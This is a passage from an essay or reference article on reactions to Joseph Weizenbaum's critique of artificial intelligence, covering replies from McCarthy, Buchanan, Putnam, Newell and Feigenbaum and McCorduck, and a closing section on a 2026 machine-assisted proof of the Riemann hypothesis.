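In 1998 he used a much graver example, telling Pörksen that the Nazis had called Jews vermin and that the metaphor had helped to legitimise mass murder. He argued that machine metaphors resemble it in one decisive respect, because they too destroy reverence for human beings. Lederberg had already answered a similar passage in the book by arguing that the worst tyrannies he could find in history, Nazism among them, had never doubted that life contains some special force. They had only claimed more than an equal share of it for their own people or creed. The Nazi example shows that degrading descriptions can prepare the way for cruelty, but not that describing people as information processors is degrading in the same way.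 The psychologists who adopted Newell and Simon's vocabulary give little reason to think it is.

Weizenbaum knew that the metaphor could be true even if it did all the harm he feared. In 1972 he listed Galileo, Darwin and Freud among those who had diminished man's view of himself, and compared science with psychoanalysis, which people enter knowing that what they learn may hurt. He was suspicious of how eagerly people accepted the idea that they were machines. A patient who instantly embraces a humiliating interpretation, and builds a new life on it, is probably in a crisis. This is a reason to examine the patient's motives, but the interpretation might still be correct.

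### No single perspective

When McCarthy listed what he took to be the book's main points, Weizenbaum replied that its main point was instead that people cannot reach the understanding they are capable of through any single view of the world, whether it comes from computers, science, religion or politics. He added that science leads to an impoverished view of life, though not a wrong one, when people take it for the only legitimate view.

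This thesis is much milder than the claim that people and computers belong to different genera. A family's financial accounts may be entirely correct, and they mislead only someone who thinks they describe the family. Similarly, the information-processing view could be right about how people solve logic problems and still leave out most of what matters about people. The milder thesis is also easier to defend, because it does not require that computers lack anything in particular or that human knowledge be impossible to describe formally.

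Weizenbaum argued partly from ordinary examples. He asked McCarthy how he knew that his children were biologically his own, and what share of the important actions of his adult life he had based on scientific knowledge. He also gave a more ambitious argument in the book's introduction. Scientific statements about the world are never certain, only more or less credible, and to find a statement credible is to judge it worth believing. Science therefore rests on human value judgments, and a scientific demonstration that all such judgments are illusions would undermine science itself. This is a fair reply to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who, as Weizenbaum read him, thought that values were illusory. It has less force against Newell and Simon, who wanted to explain how people think and did not say that thinking was an illusion. They could use human thought to study human thought without contradiction,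 just as an eye specialist uses her own eyes to study other people's.

Weizenbaum's opinion of the computer metaphor changed over the years. He was most favorable to it in his 1972 essay, where he wrote that the information-processing view of the world "qualifies as a genuine metaphor" because it lets people ask new questions about many things and supplies standards for judging the answers. He hoped that people would adopt it "as only one of many ways to see the world", and feared that lazy minds would use it to explain everything. In the same essay he attacked Simon's ant hypothesis and a colleague's remark that the brain is "merely a meat machine".

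By 1976 Weizenbaum was using "metaphor" as a term of criticism. Angus quoted a sentence from page 176 of his book in which an unwarranted claim to universality "demotes" the use of computers and programs from a scientific theory to a metaphor. Angus wondered whether Weizenbaum wanted people to give up metaphors altogether. That would rule out much invention, which Weizenbaum described as carrying symbols from one frame of reference into another. It would also rule out one of his own arguments, since he had used the relativity of motion to explain why intelligence is relative to a frame of reference. Angus's underlying complaint was that the book offers no way to tell an illuminating metaphor from a misleading one. The two tests of 1972 help somewhat, but they only identify metaphors that are useful somewhere, without showing where that usefulness ends.

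In a 1985 interview, Weizenbaum was still mainly concerned with the computer's effects. In a passage in Today in Science History, he said that the computer had driven man to "an ever more mechanistic view of himself" and that it was "terribly dangerous" to trust only science for reliable knowledge.

By 1998 Weizenbaum had returned to something close to his position of 1972. He told Pörksen that all knowledge is ultimately metaphorical, that people of course process information, and that science needs models that treat them as information processors. He now identified the colleague who had called the brain a meat machine as Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, and said the problem was the claim that the brain was *nothing more* than that. He said that if he had the authority, he would be tempted to strike phrases like "nothing other than" from every scientific text.

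Weizenbaum illustrated this with a hand on a young man's shoulder. The touch means something different if the young man is sitting in a library after a quarrel with his girlfriend than if he is in a station waiting room and the police are looking for him. No description of the touch is final, because someone can always add more of the story. Newell and Simon could have accepted that, and the deletion of "nothing other than", without changing the General Problem Solver, and Simon would have had to give up only his belief that the ant hypothesis holds for the whole man.

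## Replies from AI researchers and cognitive scientists

John McCarthy, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, all of Stanford University, reviewed *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. McCarthy ran Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Lederberg and Buchanan had worked on Dendral, the program whose command of chemistry Weizenbaum had praised in 1972. These two had little reason to defend Newell and Simon's theory, because Dendral only had to do chemistry well, whether or not people think as computers do.

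People had already discussed the three reviews widely over computer networks by September, when Lederberg (1976) told Buchanan that a printed version would reach a wider audience. The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published them together that November in its technical report series.

### McCarthy's five points

McCarthy repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics, so much of Weizenbaum's answer, dated 16 April 1976, concerns his own motives rather than the mind. In the rest, Weizenbaum listed the five main points that McCarthy had found in the book and replied to each.

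| The book's point, according to McCarthy | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans | The book sets no limit on a computer's reasoning. It attacks the habit of treating reason as a matter of power |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | Yes. Psychotherapy is one, even if the program "cures" people |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life | No view of life is simply correct or wrong. Any system of thought impoverishes people who accept no other |
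| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge | People do not rely mainly on science for what they know about their families, or for the important decisions of their lives |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | The scientists he criticised are often wrong and sometimes irresponsible, but not bad. The Department of Defense is, on the whole, bad |

The first row matters most for the view of the mind. McCarthy took the book for an argument about what machines cannot do, as did Lederberg (1976), who read Weizenbaum as predicting that no machine would ever match human creative imagination to any significant degree. Weizenbaum was partly to blame for this misreading. He had explicitly declined to set such a limit, but a reader could easily take his passages on knowledge that people cannot state for claims about the limits of machines.

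McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge other than science. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew who his own children were, and whether people had had reliable knowledge only since the founding of the Royal Society, or of the Stanford laboratory. The children are a poor example, because people use blood tests when parentage is disputed. A better example would have been a man who knows that he has hurt a friend, since nobody learns that in a laboratory. McCarthy could still have said that the man learns it by observation and inference, as scientists do. But if "science" covers all observation and inference, hardly anyone could meet his challenge.

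McCarthy thought that knowledge outside science was also worth giving to a machine. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) credits him with an early call, in 1959, for programs with common sense. But McCarthy and Weizenbaum argued about the word "science" rather than about whether a program can hold the sort of knowledge that the man has about his friend.

McCarthy's last challenge was that philosophical and moral thinking had never produced a plausible model of how human beliefs relate to the physical world. Weizenbaum replied that only someone who had mastered the entire literature could say so, and mocked McCarthy's "God-like humility". He could have refuted McCarthy with one good example, but he gave none. McCarthy's challenge also points to an attraction of the information-processing view. Right or wrong, Newell and Simon's definition of designation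 was an account of how a physical pattern can be about something, and Weizenbaum did not object to it in his reply.

Weizenbaum asked McCarthy in return whether an authentic model of man could avoid resting on philosophical and moral thinking, and concluded, "No wonder we talk past one another." McCarthy seems to have taken a model of man to be an explanation of how a physical thing can have beliefs. Weizenbaum meant something that would also show how people should treat one another, which no explanation of belief would do.

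### Buchanan's three steps

Buchanan (1976), who wrote his review for the medical magazine *The Pharos*, tried to reduce the book's 280 pages to a short argument, with some misgivings about doing so:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
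3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs, meaning tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan doubted that the opening premise holds in general, and gave voting as a counterexample, because it is desirable to treat voters as anonymous. An official who weighed ballots according to each voter's life story would take more of each person into account but run a worse election.

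Weizenbaum's remarks on surgery suggest a reply. Perhaps the rule forbids treating people *only* as objects, which counting votes does not do. But this milder rule no longer leads to the conclusion, because a computer could do one part of a job while the people in charge still consider the whole person.

The conclusion does not follow from the original rule either, because neither premise establishes that understanding someone incompletely means treating that person as less than whole. If Weizenbaum added that premise, it would rule out doctors, judges and friends along with computers, since no human being fully understands another. He could instead require only as much understanding as the task needs, but then he would have to show, task by task, that computers lack it.

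A narrower argument does work. People sometimes want to be understood by someone who has lived a human life, and a patient who goes to a therapist for that will not get it from a program, however good its advice. This argument is close to what Weizenbaum wrote about alien intelligence, and it holds even if the computer makes no mistakes. It applies to psychotherapy and perhaps to the sentencing of criminals, but not to the diagnosis of an infection, where the patient mainly wants the right answer.

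Buchanan thought Weizenbaum was more disturbed by what people had claimed for their programs than by the programs themselves. He wrote that the claims of "ten and twenty years ago" should perhaps have been that computers would simulate *some* aspects of human thought, and would complement human problem solvers without replacing them. Newell and Simon, Weizenbaum's main targets, had not adopted this sensible amendment, and their 1975 hypothesis still applied to everything with general intelligence.

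Buchanan's sharpest criticism concerned knowledge that people cannot state. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain the obligation not to treat everything as an object, and had urged scientists to heed an "inner voice". Buchanan answered that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer for knowing that he has consulted it. His reply points to a weakness in Weizenbaum's position, because even if unspoken knowledge may be real knowledge, when someone appeals to it in a dispute, others have no way to tell it from prejudice.

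Buchanan agreed with Weizenbaum that programs are hard to understand and called this a great shortcoming, but he thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. That would help a doctor or manager decide whether to overrule it, but it would not turn a patchwork of rules into a theory.

Weizenbaum never wrote a full answer to this review. In a message to Buchanan on 22 September, Weizenbaum (1976) said that the review did not offend him, but that it was deep enough to need considerable thought and careful writing, and he would not find the time. He wrote a five-page reply to McCarthy, who had made him angry. He had also sent comments to Lederberg, who changed one sentence.

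### Putnam's different kind of computer

Peter Putnam (not the philosopher Hilary Putnam) was a far more sympathetic reader. In his January 1978 essay, he accepted Weizenbaum's view that brains must be calculators of a different "genus" from computers, but found it hard to see what that genus could be. A general-purpose computer can carry out any well-defined procedure, so it can imitate any other computer.

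Putnam thought the difference between computers and brains might lie in where symbols come from. A symbol is either present or absent, it excludes other symbols, and it comes before or after them. Engineers build these properties into a computer's parts, so the rules for handling symbols hold almost regardless of the parts' physics, as long as the parts work. In a brain, Putnam suggested, symbols might emerge from interactions across the whole system. People would still manipulate symbols, but the basic laws of the brain would not be about symbols.

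He also denied that success in describing thought as information processing is evidence that thought *is* information processing. A program can simulate anything, so in his view programming describes things but predicts nothing by itself. He compared it to mathematics, where the same function can be written as a power series or as a sum of sines and cosines, and it makes sense to ask which form is useful but not which is right. Similarly, physicists once explained the light atoms emit by imagining springs inside the atom, and they could fit any new data by adding enough springs.

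This objection is strong against the general thesis that people are information processors, because that thesis is compatible with almost any behaviour. It is much weaker against particular programs. For example, experiments could have refuted EPAM's assumption about how long people take to memorise a chunk.

Putnam's alternative drew on parts of one-person game theory, the mathematics of a single player's choices. He observed that people are concerned with conflicts over how to behave, never with behaving as such, and that they always weigh two courses of action at a time and stop thinking about a conflict once they have resolved it. He thought a theory of the brain might begin with such conflicts and show how explicit questions and answers develop from them. He found the goals in computer models superficial by comparison, and wondered whether human goals might have the underlying unity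 that religions often claim for them. Putnam said he was only hinting at the kind of mathematics that might be needed, and he made no testable prediction.

Some AI researchers soon took up a related idea in a new wave of work on highly parallel networks, which Newell dates to about 1980. The elements of these networks exchange continuous signals and have no symbols of their own. ChatGPT and Centaur, much later descendants of these networks, learned to use language without anyone giving them its rules. They lend some support to Putnam's suspicion that an intelligent system need not be built on rules for symbols, and this is a problem for Newell and Simon. But they run on ordinary computers, so they do not support Weizenbaum's claim that people and computers belong to different genera.

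### Newell's nearest approach to a reply

Neither Newell nor Simon seems to have published a direct reply to the book. Newell came closest in his history of AI, which he organised around three dozen "intellectual issues" that had divided researchers, such as whether a machine can have purposes. He left out "the dehumanization of people by reduction to mechanism", for which he cited Weizenbaum, because such issues did not generally seem to affect the course of the science. He added that astronomy, biology and physics had each aroused similar concern in their time. But he granted that the issue lay behind all work in the field and undoubtedly influenced people's decisions about whether to enter it.

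This deals with only half of the book. Weizenbaum had also made scientific objections, among them that GPS was a patchwork and that puzzles cannot show whether the ant hypothesis holds for the whole man. By filing the book under ethics, Newell avoided having to answer them. (He warned his readers that he was "a partisan in some of the history here".)

Newell observed that critics who rely on the limits of machines denied them whichever mental ability seemed puzzling at the time: purpose in the 1940s, intelligence in the 1950s and learning in the 1960s. This objection does not apply to Weizenbaum's argument about alien intelligence, because that argument does not depend on machines lacking any ability.

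Newell was closer to Weizenbaum on emotion than either man acknowledged. He wrote that the separation of reason from feeling had been an issue for AI since the field began but had never played a major role, no doubt partly because the field's engineers cared most about useful functions such as problem solving and learning. He expected the issue to become prominent one day. Weizenbaum had complained of the same gap when he asked what anyone could learn about a grieving person from Simon's laboratory tasks.

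Psychologists seem to have written little about the book, perhaps because an attack on GPS would not have threatened their work. According to Newell's history, most of those who saw people as information processors had turned to the structure of memory by the mid-1960s, and problem solving had become a minor area of psychology.

### The exchange with Feigenbaum and McCorduck

Weizenbaum returned to the subject in October 1983, when he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for *The New York Review of Books*. Edward Feigenbaum, who had also worked on Dendral, wrote the book with Pamela McCorduck, a science writer who had published a history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, in 1979. *The Fifth Generation* was about a Japanese project to build computers that could reason, make judgments and understand speech. Weizenbaum recalled Simon and Newell's 1958 announcement that machines would handle the mind's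 whole range of problems within the visible future. He wrote that this ambition "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

He thought the Japanese project's prospects depended on what its promoters meant by their words. By the standards Simon and Newell had apparently used in 1958, when they said machines already thought, little remained to be done. But if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the chances of anything like full success were "very dim".

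Weizenbaum traced the ambition to a belief that every aspect of human existence can be described precisely. He recalled that when people asked the mathematician John von Neumann whether computers could think, von Neumann would reply that if they described exactly what they wanted a computer to do, someone could program it to do so. Weizenbaum did not believe that everything human could be described this way. However, a program that learns from examples does not need such a description.

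He also ridiculed the idea that computers produce information. When a computer adds 2 and 5 to get 7, the calculation loses information, because nobody can work out from the 7 which numbers went in. He thought Feigenbaum and McCorduck had even less justification for predicting that machines would take over producing the world's future knowledge.

The letters by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum in the magazine that December did not advance the argument about the mind. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote a mocking open letter to "Dear Joe", saying that his friends in computer science were bored after a decade of the same complaints. Weizenbaum had attacked their description of a robot that listens tirelessly to old people's stories. They called it an obvious joke and offered him an expert system to help him recognise jokes. They also suggested that he substitute "reading and writing" for the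 computer in the passages he had quoted, since much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word. That is a fair answer to someone who condemns a technology for its worst uses, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can understand anything. Weizenbaum replied that he was still waiting to hear how computers produce information.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Weizenbaum's 1983 judgement no longer holds for mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities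 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Simon and Newell expected a computer to prove an important new theorem within ten years, and they were badly wrong about the timing. But Weizenbaum had called their ambition absurd, which is a stronger charge than calling it premature. Insisting on the usual meanings of words doesn't help him much either, because proving the Riemann hypothesis is reasoning in any usual sense of the word. However, the 1958 statement covered every kind of problem to which people apply their minds, including how to console a friend, and a proof about prime numbers cannot show that machines can handle all of them.

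The proof also undermines what Weizenbaum wrote about information and knowledge. The conclusion of a proof is already contained in its axioms, so by the reasoning he applied to 2 and 5, Claude produced no new information. Yet mathematicians have learned whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a machine can add to the world's knowledge without producing information in his sense.

The proof does not affect Weizenbaum's 1976 argument, which concerned matters that people understand through living a human life, and number theory is not one of them. It would count heavily against the prediction about creative imagination that Lederberg attributed to him. Lederberg thought nobody could test that prediction without "tangible advances" in the machines.

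The proof also does not show whether people think as computers do. Newell and Simon required their simulations to stay within the limits of human thinking, but nobody required this of Claude. To use the proof as evidence for Newell and Simon's theory, someone would have to compare the steps Claude took to find it with the steps of a mathematician at work, as they had compared GPS with students thinking aloud.
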